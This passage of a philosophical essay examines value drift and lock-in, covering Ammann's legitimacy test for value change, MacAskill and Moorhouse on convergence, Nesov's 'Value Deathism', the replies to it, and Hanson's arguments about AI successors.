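All this assumes that people's ultimate values can change, which some writers doubt. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that they can. People may replace a value, add one, or refine one they have. For example, someone who thinks honesty means not saying false things may come to think it also rules out misleading silence. Such a refinement is a real change if the person could have developed differently. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist or come to support a strong state that keeps the peace, and nothing about the child determines which.

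Ammann mainly argues that people keep encountering situations that their minds had no way to represent before. Nobody can have a settled view of something they have never conceived of, so they have to form one. She also draws on the philosophers L. A. Paul, who describes experiences such as becoming a parent that change people in ways they can't fully foresee, and Agnes Callard, who describes people who set out to acquire a value, such as a love of fine food, that they can so far only partly appreciate.

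One objection is that only shallow values change, and that they do so to serve a deeper value that stays fixed. On this view, a man who learns to love poetry has only found a new source of pleasure. Ammann answers that a theorist can always invent a deeper value to explain any change, and that knowing the man seeks pleasure doesn't let us predict whether he will take up poetry or jazz.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how a change comes about, whatever the resulting value. For example, the change is legitimate if someone suspects that jazz is worth loving and goes to concerts until he loves it, but not if a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make him love it. She suggests that legitimacy depends on how far people direct the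 process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it. She offers this as a starting point, and some cases fall in between, such as a person who comes to love jazz because a video site kept recommending it.

Persuasion fits the test fairly well. A citizen directs the process when she hears both sides of a debate about ownership and can walk away. If an AI designs every message around her weaknesses, she can still turn off the screen, but she may never want to. The freedom to stop protects people only if the influence doesn't take away their wish to stop.

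Ageing is a harder case. Nobody directs it or can reverse it, yet few people would call it unjust when someone cares more about security at 60 than at 30. The question becomes practical with dementia. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) asks whether people deciding for someone with dementia should follow that person's former values or present perspective. Ammann's test can't settle this because it concerns how a change happened, not which values should count afterwards.

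Learning a new fact isn't always voluntary either. A citizen who meets the first talking emulation can't undo the meeting. But she can discuss it, wait, and revise her first opinion, so the test can still distinguish a careful response from one that somebody forced on her.

A person can freely change their own values in a way they can't later correct. For example, a man might choose, after long thought, to make himself want to be property and never reconsider. A limit on irreversible edits would stop him, but it would also overrule a free choice. The legitimacy test can also block good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone permanently peaceful, unless everyone could opt out. Ammann accepts this drawback because she thinks ignoring legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

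### When every step wins approval

Even a series of legitimate changes could end badly. Suppose AI does exactly what living people want, and keeps track of their wishes as they change. It also advises them, entertains them, and develops drugs, gene therapies and brain implants that can alter what they want. They ask it to remove their tendency to cruelty, and it does. It then serves the people they have become, who ask for another change. After thousands of such steps, each approved by the people who took it, their descendants might have values that the original people would find horrifying.

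This resembles the pacifist who takes one pill after another, except that the AI also helps to shape what people ask for next. A simple model shows what could limit this drift. Suppose the founders would reject values at a distance of 1 from the original ones, and each change moves society's values 0.01 in a random direction. After 10,000 changes, the typical distance is 1, and after a million it is 10. But if something pulls values 1% of the way back towards the original ones before each change, the typical distance never exceeds about 0.07.

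Inherited human nature may now provide such a pull. Fashions and ideologies change, but children are still born with much the same appetites and emotions. Gene editing could weaken the pull, because parents could pass on edited emotions as easily as the original ones. The founders could build a substitute, for instance by requiring each large change to be approved by people who had not undergone the earlier ones. But too strong a pull would also undo improvements.

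Some people reply that the danger comes from confusing means with ends. Instrumental values should change in response to new facts. For example, someone who thinks a group of people can't suffer should start to care how the group is treated once they learn that it can. New facts give no such reason to change ultimate values, so they think a competent AI would identify those values and hold them fixed.

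People often can't say which of their values they hold for their own sake. Hunger feels like an end in itself, although it evolved because it helped people survive, and millions now pay for drugs such as Ozempic that weaken it. Many religious believers want to want better things, so changing their own values is one of their goals. If the founders couldn't say whether they opposed ownership in itself or because it causes suffering, an AI would have to decide that for them before it could preserve their values.

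A very capable AI might also see the danger and warn people. Whether it would do more depends on its goal. If it serves only the living, it has no reason to side with the dead against them. To change that, its makers would have to give earlier generations some say from the start, and decide how much.

### When to make permanent choices

Waiting lets people learn more before they decide, but it also leaves the decision to people with different values. Suppose one of five generations must make an irreversible choice, such as whether to put the community's rule into a constitution that machines enforce forever. The loss from ignorance is 10 if the first generation decides and falls by 1.5 with each later generation. Values drift one unit per generation, and each generation also suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between its values and those of the generation that decides.

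| Generation that decides | Cost to the first generation | Total cost to all five |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 80 |
| Second | 9.5 | 57.5 |
| Third | 11 | 45 |
| Fourth | 14.5 | 42.5 |
| Fifth | 20 | 50 |

The first generation would like the second to decide, but it can foresee that the second, for the same reason, would leave the decision to the third. The third would then decide, because it expects the fourth to leave the decision to the fifth. The first generation would rather decide now than have the third decide, so it does. The best outcome for all five together would have been to wait for the fourth to decide.

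Later generations could in principle pay earlier ones to be patient, for example by taking on their debts. A binding rule that named the fourth generation would also work, if the others could trust it. But the total counts every generation's values as equally good, so founders who think drift towards ownership is wrong would reject it.

If values fluctuate around a stable average instead of moving steadily away, a generation with typical values can safely put off a permanent choice of values, because its successors will probably resemble it, but a generation with unusual values has a reason to choose while it can. The permanent choice may therefore be made by the people whose values are least representative.

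### Whether reflection would bring agreement

The long reflection and short, renewable pauses would both postpone permanent choices. MacAskill hopes the short pauses could lead to a viatopia, a society on course for a nearly ideal future. He thinks a little reflection may show decision-makers that they need more. The process could take months if they trust AI advisers, or thousands of years if they insist on thinking everything through themselves. A reader of his post warns that people who favour rapid progress may refuse even a one-month pause if its supporters admit it could become a very long one.

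Reflection could most easily settle which changes to prevent if it led everyone to the same values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse doubt that it would. They think much of today's agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of both, they will have to choose between ultimate aims. Pressure to conform also hides differences. For example, in 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also reflected very little so far, and their values may move much further apart as they reflect more.

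Past moral progress is weak evidence that convergence will continue. Many groups won their rights by protesting and organising. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and never complain, which may be the most important case for the community's rule.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trouble whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, most people may find the truth alien, and may avoid learning it or refuse to act on it. If they don't, nothing guarantees that people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways will reach the same moral views. Even two utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of mind should have them. If they had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they would have only a 12% chance of agreeing on all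 of them.

Greater wealth might make people more generous, since they would have plenty left after meeting their own needs, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Forethought's essay estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in trade between people who still disagree. If one group wanted the Milky Way for a comfortable version of present life and another wanted distant galaxies for as many happy beings as possible, both could get nearly everything they wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds well, if doing so cost the majority little. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill now estimates that if humanity survives, the future will be 5% to 10% as good as it could be, up from less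 than 1%.

Trade requires power to remain spread among people with different values, and it works badly between groups that want the same resources for incompatible ends. Trade also gives people an opportunity to make threats. Someone who cared nothing about digital minds could threaten to create a billion slaves unless the community handed over its resources. If the community gave in, it would have fewer resources for what it valued. If it refused, the person might break its rule on an enormous scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse think preventing such threats is worth a great deal of effort, even if it requires large sacrifices.

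## Whether calling the problem unsolvable is fatalism

Deciding which changes to prevent is useful in practice only if somebody can prevent them. Many people doubt that anyone can, and some add that value drift wouldn't be so bad. In *Value Deathism*, a short 2010 essay on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov accused such people of making peace with a disaster because they saw no way to stop it.

### Nesov's argument

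"Deathism" is an unfriendly name for the view that death is acceptable or even good. Nesov thinks people come to hold it because they don't want to die, believe they can hardly avoid it, and find the combination hard to bear. Some decide that death isn't real, because there is an afterlife, and others that it is desirable. He sees the same habit of mind in people who expect values to drift. His argument runs roughly as follows:

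1. People who think a loss is almost impossible to avoid tend to talk themselves into finding it acceptable.
2. Whether anyone can prevent a loss and whether it is bad are separate questions, so the answer to one shouldn't influence the answer to the other.
3. If future agents have different values from ours, they won't shape the future by ours, and by our standards it will be far worse than it could have been.
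4. Gradual change leads to the same place as sudden change. It only looks more normal.
5. So losing the future to drift is unacceptable, even if nobody can prevent it.

Nesov was attacking remarks by Goertzel and Hanson. Goertzel had written that "human value has evolved and morphed over time and will continue to do so", and that he thought it "fairly robust". Hanson agreed that "it is ok (if not ideal) if our descendants' values deviate from ours", and said that trying to set up a world government soon to prevent this seemed more dangerous than letting values drift.

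Neither remark fits the diagnosis very well. Goertzel expects much of what matters to survive the changes, so he disputes the third premise. Hanson concedes a loss when he writes "if not ideal", and then weighs it against the drawbacks of prevention. In a 2018 passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson sounds resigned to value drift but hasn't talked himself into liking it. He calls it, for now, "one of those possibly lamentable facts of life that we cannot change".

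A motive for holding a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Optimists have motives too, since someone who can't bear the thought of losing the future may overrate the chance of saving it. A better way to find out what people think of drift is to ask whether they would prevent it if doing so had no downsides. Suppose pressing a button would stop anyone from ever bringing back slavery. People who would press it see the drift as a loss and doubt only the means of preventing it, while people who would refuse to press it disagree with Nesov about what is good, which his second premise doesn't address.

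The fourth premise is partly right. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation about AI between Hanson and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson suggests that people could accept a change of 1% per generation, even if it led somewhere very different, but not an abrupt takeover, partly because a takeover gives them less chance to influence what replaces them. Suppose each generation's world is worth 1% less by the founders' standards than the one before. After 460 generations, or about 11,500 years, only 1% of the value remains. Over all time, the slow decline produces as much good as 100 generations at full value, while a sudden total loss today produces none. Over a million years, or about 40,000 generations, both lose more than 99% of the possible value. But 100 generations matter a great deal to the people who live in them, and a slow decline leaves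 time to notice and correct it.

### Replies to Nesov

Squaring the circle means drawing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses. A mathematician proved in 1882 that this is impossible. One reader of Nesov's essay argued that a person whose ultimate aim was to square the circle should stop trying, and even stop wanting to, once he learned of the proof.

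Someone trying to square the circle exactly should certainly stop, because it has been proved impossible with compass and straightedge. Philosophers say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But it isn't a mistake to wish for the impossible, as a widow does when she wishes her husband were alive. The circle-squarer can also still approximate. With perfect instruments, he could draw a square that matched the circle's area to within one part in ten million. The comparison with value drift is also weak because nobody has proved that drift is unavoidable.

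Another reader said he would love to be the undisputed ruler of the universe, but thinks it so unlikely that he doesn't try, and expects trying would backfire. He separates desirability from feasibility, as Nesov asks, and still has no reason to act. Nesov's conclusion is about how bad the loss would be, so a person can fully accept it without thinking any particular effort is worthwhile.

The "our" in the third premise's "our values" could refer to modern, Western, educated people, or to every civilisation so far, which would limit the values to a shared core, such as the view that one shouldn't stab a person who has just saved one's life. The reader who drew this distinction thought that Goertzel and Hanson meant the first and Yudkowsky the second. If so, part of their disagreement is a misunderstanding. Local values have changed many times, and few people miss all the old ones. Losing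 the shared core would be much worse, and there is less in the past to reassure us about it.

Hanson doubts that there is such a core. In Lantz's paraphrase, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that deep values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed little. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness, and that human values could in time change to any degree. He also asks how general a value has to be before its loss matters. A person may not mind losing a song if hip hop survives, losing hip hop if music survives, or losing music if people still enjoy something equally complex and difficult. Hanson finds no principle for stopping at one level. The community's rule has levels too, from a ban on slave contracts to a wish that no mind should live wholly under another's control. Grace replies that people have reason to preserve whatever they do value. That is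 true, but it doesn't help founders who can't tell which level they value.

Present values may also include a wish to defer to people who know more. One of Nesov's readers said he would want his values to respond to the future if he lived to see it, and would otherwise like the decisions to go to people who had seen it. Another said his ancestors condemned lending at interest, and guessed that they would change their minds if they saw how well loans work in a modern economy. These are endorsed changes, so the third premise doesn't apply to them. A participant who shared Nesov's concern described such cases as extending existing values to new situations.

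The strength of this reply depends on why our successors' values differ from ours. Deferring to them makes sense if their values changed because they learned something. But if Hanson is right that arguments cause few changes in values, much of their disagreement with us won't come from better information, and the appeal to wiser successors is much weaker. Hanson would also let them choose because he thinks it is fair to give descendants the freedom that parents give their children. He also thinks people learn by doing, so engineers in 1960 probably wouldn't have come up with much if they had spent 20 years thinking about computers before building any more.

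Hanson's main reply, though, is about the harm that prevention would do. Besides the dangers of central power, he fears that a civilisation afraid of change would stay in the solar system, because it couldn't control colonists around other stars, and would slowly decay. He would rather have descendants who spread through the galaxies with values he finds strange. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, largely agrees about the dangers of global control but would accept them to avoid an AI that destroyed everything good. Hanson also doubts that a delay would help in the long run. A reader of the conversations disagreed, arguing that a civilisation with a billion years ahead of it has time to spend more than ten of them on the question. A pause of a thousand years would take a millionth of that time.

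Hanson accepts drift only up to a point, since he later warned about cultural drift on The Jim Rutt Show. There he was alarmed that a culture may lose the ability to sustain itself, not that its values may come to differ from today's.

### The idle argument

Fatalism, as people commonly use the word, is the belief that an outcome will be the same whatever anyone does, so that effort is pointless. Some philosophers object to this usage. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) points out that fatalists need not think human action ineffectual. What they all deny is free will. The idea that effort is pointless belongs to an ancient puzzle called the idle argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in steps:

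1. If fate has decided that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you consult a doctor.
2. If fate has decided that you won't recover, you won't, whether or not you consult a doctor.
3. Fate has decided one or the other.
4. So it is futile to consult a doctor.

The third-century BC Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this argument. According to Cicero's *De Fato*, he held that some events are simple. If Socrates is fated to die today, he will die today whatever he does. Other events are "confatal", meaning that they are fated together with what they depend on. Laius can't father Oedipus without sleeping with his wife, and Milo can't compete at Olympia without an opponent. In the same way, it may be fated both that the patient will consult a doctor and that he will recover as a result.

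The encyclopedia calls this reply exactly right, but adds that fatalism may still cause other problems for deliberation and that it is hard to say which step of the argument fails. The error likely lies in the phrase "whether or not". The fact that a patient will recover doesn't imply that he would have recovered if he had stayed at home.

The sentence "values will drift whether or not anyone builds safeguards" has the same gap. Even if values will drift, the reason may be that nobody will build the safeguards. A pessimist has to show that drift would happen whatever anyone did, like the death of Socrates in Cicero's example and unlike Milo's match. One way would be to show that competition always ends with the same values. Hanson accepts that the starting point wouldn't matter if evolutionary pressures were simple and strong enough to produce a single outcome, but he thinks the world is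 too complex for that. He expects some legacies to last, because cities stay where their founders put them and old choices of computer language persist.

Neither Hanson nor Goertzel is a fatalist in the usual sense. Hanson warns that a world government might do too much harm in suppressing drift, and that warning would be pointless if no one could affect the outcome. His 2018 verdict also applies only to the present.

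People who complain of fatalism often object to what a belief does to those who hold it. A patient who hears a bleak prognosis may stop taking his medicine, but this doesn't make the prognosis wrong. In some cases, though, discouragement helps make the belief true. Suppose a treaty against owning minds needs eight of ten powers, and each will sign only if it expects at least seven others to do so. All ten sign if they all expect the treaty to succeed, but if they all think it is hopeless, none signs and the treaty fails as they predicted. Pessimists about such a treaty therefore have a reason to check their forecast carefully before publishing it, and to avoid saying "impossible" when they mean "unlikely".

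### What effort could change without perfect stability

Even if perfect stability is impossible, effort may delay drift, slow it or change its direction. Suppose the community's rule has a one in 1,000 chance of falling each year without safeguards, and the best possible safeguards reduce that to one in 10,000. Over a million years the rule will almost certainly fall in either case, but on average it lasts 10,000 years with safeguards and 1,000 without. If a million people would be enslaved at any given time after the rule fell, the safeguards would prevent an average of about nine billion person-years of slavery.

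A small push in a constant direction can matter more than larger random changes. Take again the society whose values move 0.01 in a random direction with each change, so that after a million changes they are typically 10 units from where they began. Suppose people also add a push of 0.0001 towards greater kindness each time. Each push is a hundredth the size of the random step, but because the pushes all point the same way, they add up to 100 units over a million changes, ten times the typical random movement. Nobody could predict exactly where the society would end up, but it would very probably be kinder.

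The push has to last, however. If it stopped after the first thousand changes, it would have moved the society by only 0.1, far less than the later random movement. So an effort to steer drift itself needs something stable, such as an institution that keeps pushing, and this brings back part of the original problem. That part is easier, because the institution can fail now and then and still produce most of the intended effect.

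### A decision with invented numbers

Whether to work on the problem depends on how the chance of success compares with the costs and the risk of making things worse. Let *p* be the chance that the problem is solvable, *d* the amount by which a project raises the chance of success if it is, and *V* the value at stake. Let *C* be the project's cost, *q* the added chance that it locks in bad values, and *L* the loss if it does. The project is worth undertaking if

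*p* · *d* · *V* > *C* + *q* · *L*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose *p* is 0.2, so the problem is probably unsolvable, *d* is 0.01, *V* and *L* are both 1,000, and *C* is 0.5. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 2. If *q* is 0.001, the expected cost is 0.5 + 0.001 × 1,000, or 1.5, and the project is worth doing. If *q* is 0.002, the expected cost is 2.5 and the project isn't worth doing. The expected benefit and cost are equal when *q* is 0.0015.

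Someone who gives the problem only a one in five chance of being solvable can therefore have good reason to work on it, while someone who is sure it is solvable can have good reason to leave a particular project alone. Even at *p* = 1, the project in this example is not worth doing if *q*, the risk that it backfires, is above 0.0095. That risk matters as much as whether the problem is solvable, which is what optimists and pessimists usually argue about, and it differs greatly between projects. It is probably low for a study of how learning changes an AI's goals, but it is much higher for a programme to build machines that enforce a constitution forever.

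The size of the future doesn't settle the matter either. If *V* and *L* were both a million times larger, the cost *C* would hardly matter, and the project would be worthwhile only if *p* · *d* exceeded *q*. At *q* = 0.002, the two sides would be practically equal.

The formula also counts only complete success. Suppose that, in the 80% of cases where the problem is unsolvable, the project still delays drift, and that this delay is worth 1. That raises the expected benefit by 0.8, to 2.8, which makes the project worthwhile even when *q* is 0.002.

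### The opposite charge

Pessimists may give up too early, but people who are confident of a solution may use it too early or force it on others. Nesov's argument doesn't specify which values are at stake, so anyone can use it. MacAskill notes in his Forethought essay that leaving one's values unprotected can look reckless, since fascists might one day take over, but a fascist could say the same about liberal democracy. Rulers have often acted on such reasoning. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

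MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could help authoritarian governments identify dissenters by sifting vast amounts of data. A confident group with such a tool might stop listening to critics just as its mistakes became permanent.

Lock-in can also happen without force. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on new people whose opinions nobody has fixed in advance. If parents could design their children's values, and companies the values of their AIs, each might make a small, well-meant choice in favour of current norms. Together, those choices could end that kind of progress.

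*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how norms develop in a population that uses AI often. It highlights the risk of value lock-in when the AI's alignment doesn't adapt. If everyone consulted an assistant that kept to the norms of the year it was trained, it could hold a society to those norms without anyone having decided that it should. An assistant that simply followed its users would have the opposite fault, because its values could drift with theirs.

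### Whether effects wash out

A different kind of pessimist grants that actions matter now but expects their effects to fade, or "wash out", over long periods. MacAskill's essay responds to a common version of this view that makes an exception for human extinction. It holds that people who care about the distant future should try to prevent extinction but shouldn't expect to improve what comes afterwards.

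MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Human extinction would then mainly change who lives here. If the replacements were about as good as humans, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than people usually suppose. Anyone who still thinks it very important must believe that some civilisations are predictably better than others, which is the kind of judgement the objection was supposed to rule out.

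An effect can last if something makes it permanent before it fades. Suppose again that each century there is a 1% chance that voters repeal the community's rule if it is in force, and a 20% chance that they restore it if it is not. A campaign that decides whether the rule is in force today changes the chance that it is in force a thousand years from now by only 9 percentage points, and two thousand years from now by less than 1. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance per century that machines make whatever law is then in force permanent. The campaign then raises the chance that the rule becomes permanent by nearly 5 points. If the machines instead have a 20% chance per century of doing this, the campaign raises it by 54 points. MacAskill suggests that America's founders could prove to be an example. Their liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for more than 250 years, and an American-led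 world might build them into institutions that AI enforces.

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can justifiably believe that any action now available, including action to prevent extinction, will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. His cluelessness argument is that people can't tell which actions are more likely to do good that far ahead, and that even nuclear war or human extinction might have better consequences than avoiding it. His infinite argument is that every action has some chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects, which outweigh any finite effect.

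Taken alone, the infinite argument would swamp next year's effects too, so it counts against adding up all possible consequences without limit, not against caring about the distant future. Cluelessness is harder to answer, because an effect can last and still be bad. For example, a strict ban on owning minds might make the community slow to build digital minds, and so leave most of space to rivals who own billions of them. MacAskill's mechanisms explain how a choice could persist, but they give less assurance that people can tell a good choice from a bad one.

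In an earlier essay, Schwitzgebel also argued that humanity would eventually go extinct if the risk of extinction were 1% or more per century. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) finds his objections to longtermism unpersuasive. His extinction argument, like any argument from a constant hazard, fails if the risk falls fast enough.

Schwitzgebel doesn't claim effort is useless. In The Latecomer's *Don't Make Moral Calculations Based on the Far Future*, he accepts that people can make guesses about the next hundred years and perhaps the next thousand, but he gives no weight to the well-being of anyone alive in a billion years. The million years the community hopes for lie between these limits. A fatalist thinks the outcome will be the same whatever people do, whereas Schwitzgebel thinks their actions may have enormous consequences that nobody can foresee.

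### Whether drift makes replacement acceptable

If human values will drift anyway, perhaps people should worry less about AIs replacing humanity. Hanson argues for something like this in the conversations that Lantz paraphrases. Companies train AIs to act as if they shared human values because such products sell, and he notes that schools and families shape children similarly. He therefore expects AIs to inherit many human concerns and continue old arguments, such as the one between Plato and Aristotle.

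Hanson adds that favouring one's family or region helps to spread one's own genes or ideas, but favouring one's own generation over later ones, or people on Earth over descendants who move into space, doesn't. He thinks favouring biological humans over AIs is a similar mistake, because AIs can carry human ideas into the future even if they can't carry human genes.

Grace objects that a world where a number in a ledger keeps rising but nobody experiences anything would be missing whatever she cares about. Hanson answers that customers who want conscious AIs will pay for them. Grace suspects that many buyers would prefer machines without feelings. Mowshowitz could mostly accept a galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, because he broadly approves of how humans adapt to their circumstances, but he doesn't trust AIs in the same way. Hanson replies that such critics need to show both that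 AIs' values would drift beyond acceptable limits and that the values of humans without AI wouldn't.

Someone may think that values would eventually drift out of bounds whether humans or AIs direct the future, and still care how soon it happens. Tomasik expects that, without vigorous efforts to preserve goals, AGI would speed up drift considerably, because people can edit a computer's goals far more easily than a brain's. Suppose a human-directed future loses half its value by present standards every 5,000 years. Over all time, it produces as much good as about 7,200 years at its starting value. If AIs shortened the halving period to 50 years, the total would fall to about 72 years. Both totals are tiny compared with a billion years, and in that sense inevitable drift does lower the stakes, but the difference between them is still longer than recorded history.

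The argument from drift also doesn't affect some objections to replacement. If AIs killed everyone alive, the victims would lose their lives regardless of what anyone valued a million years later. One reader of the conversations said he feels much more responsible for the part of the future he can foresee, and doesn't see why changes in the distant future should weaken the values he holds now.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a modern version of Nesov's first premise. It predicts that ideologies presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about. A reader doubted that relief from distress explains much of these ideologies' appeal. Even if it does, Hanson's claims about how AIs will inherit human values could still be true, so critics have to answer them on their merits.

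Mowshowitz says that if most people believed Hanson's forecast about AI, they would oppose AI. Hanson agrees, and says they would oppose nearly all change if they understood how strange the future is likely to be. He would bet against them, but he doesn't say he is confident that they are wrong. He says people today exist because their ancestors didn't foresee what was coming and join forces to prevent it. That gives people today a reason to be glad of their ancestors' ignorance, but it doesn't show that the ancestors would have been wrong, by their own values, to object.
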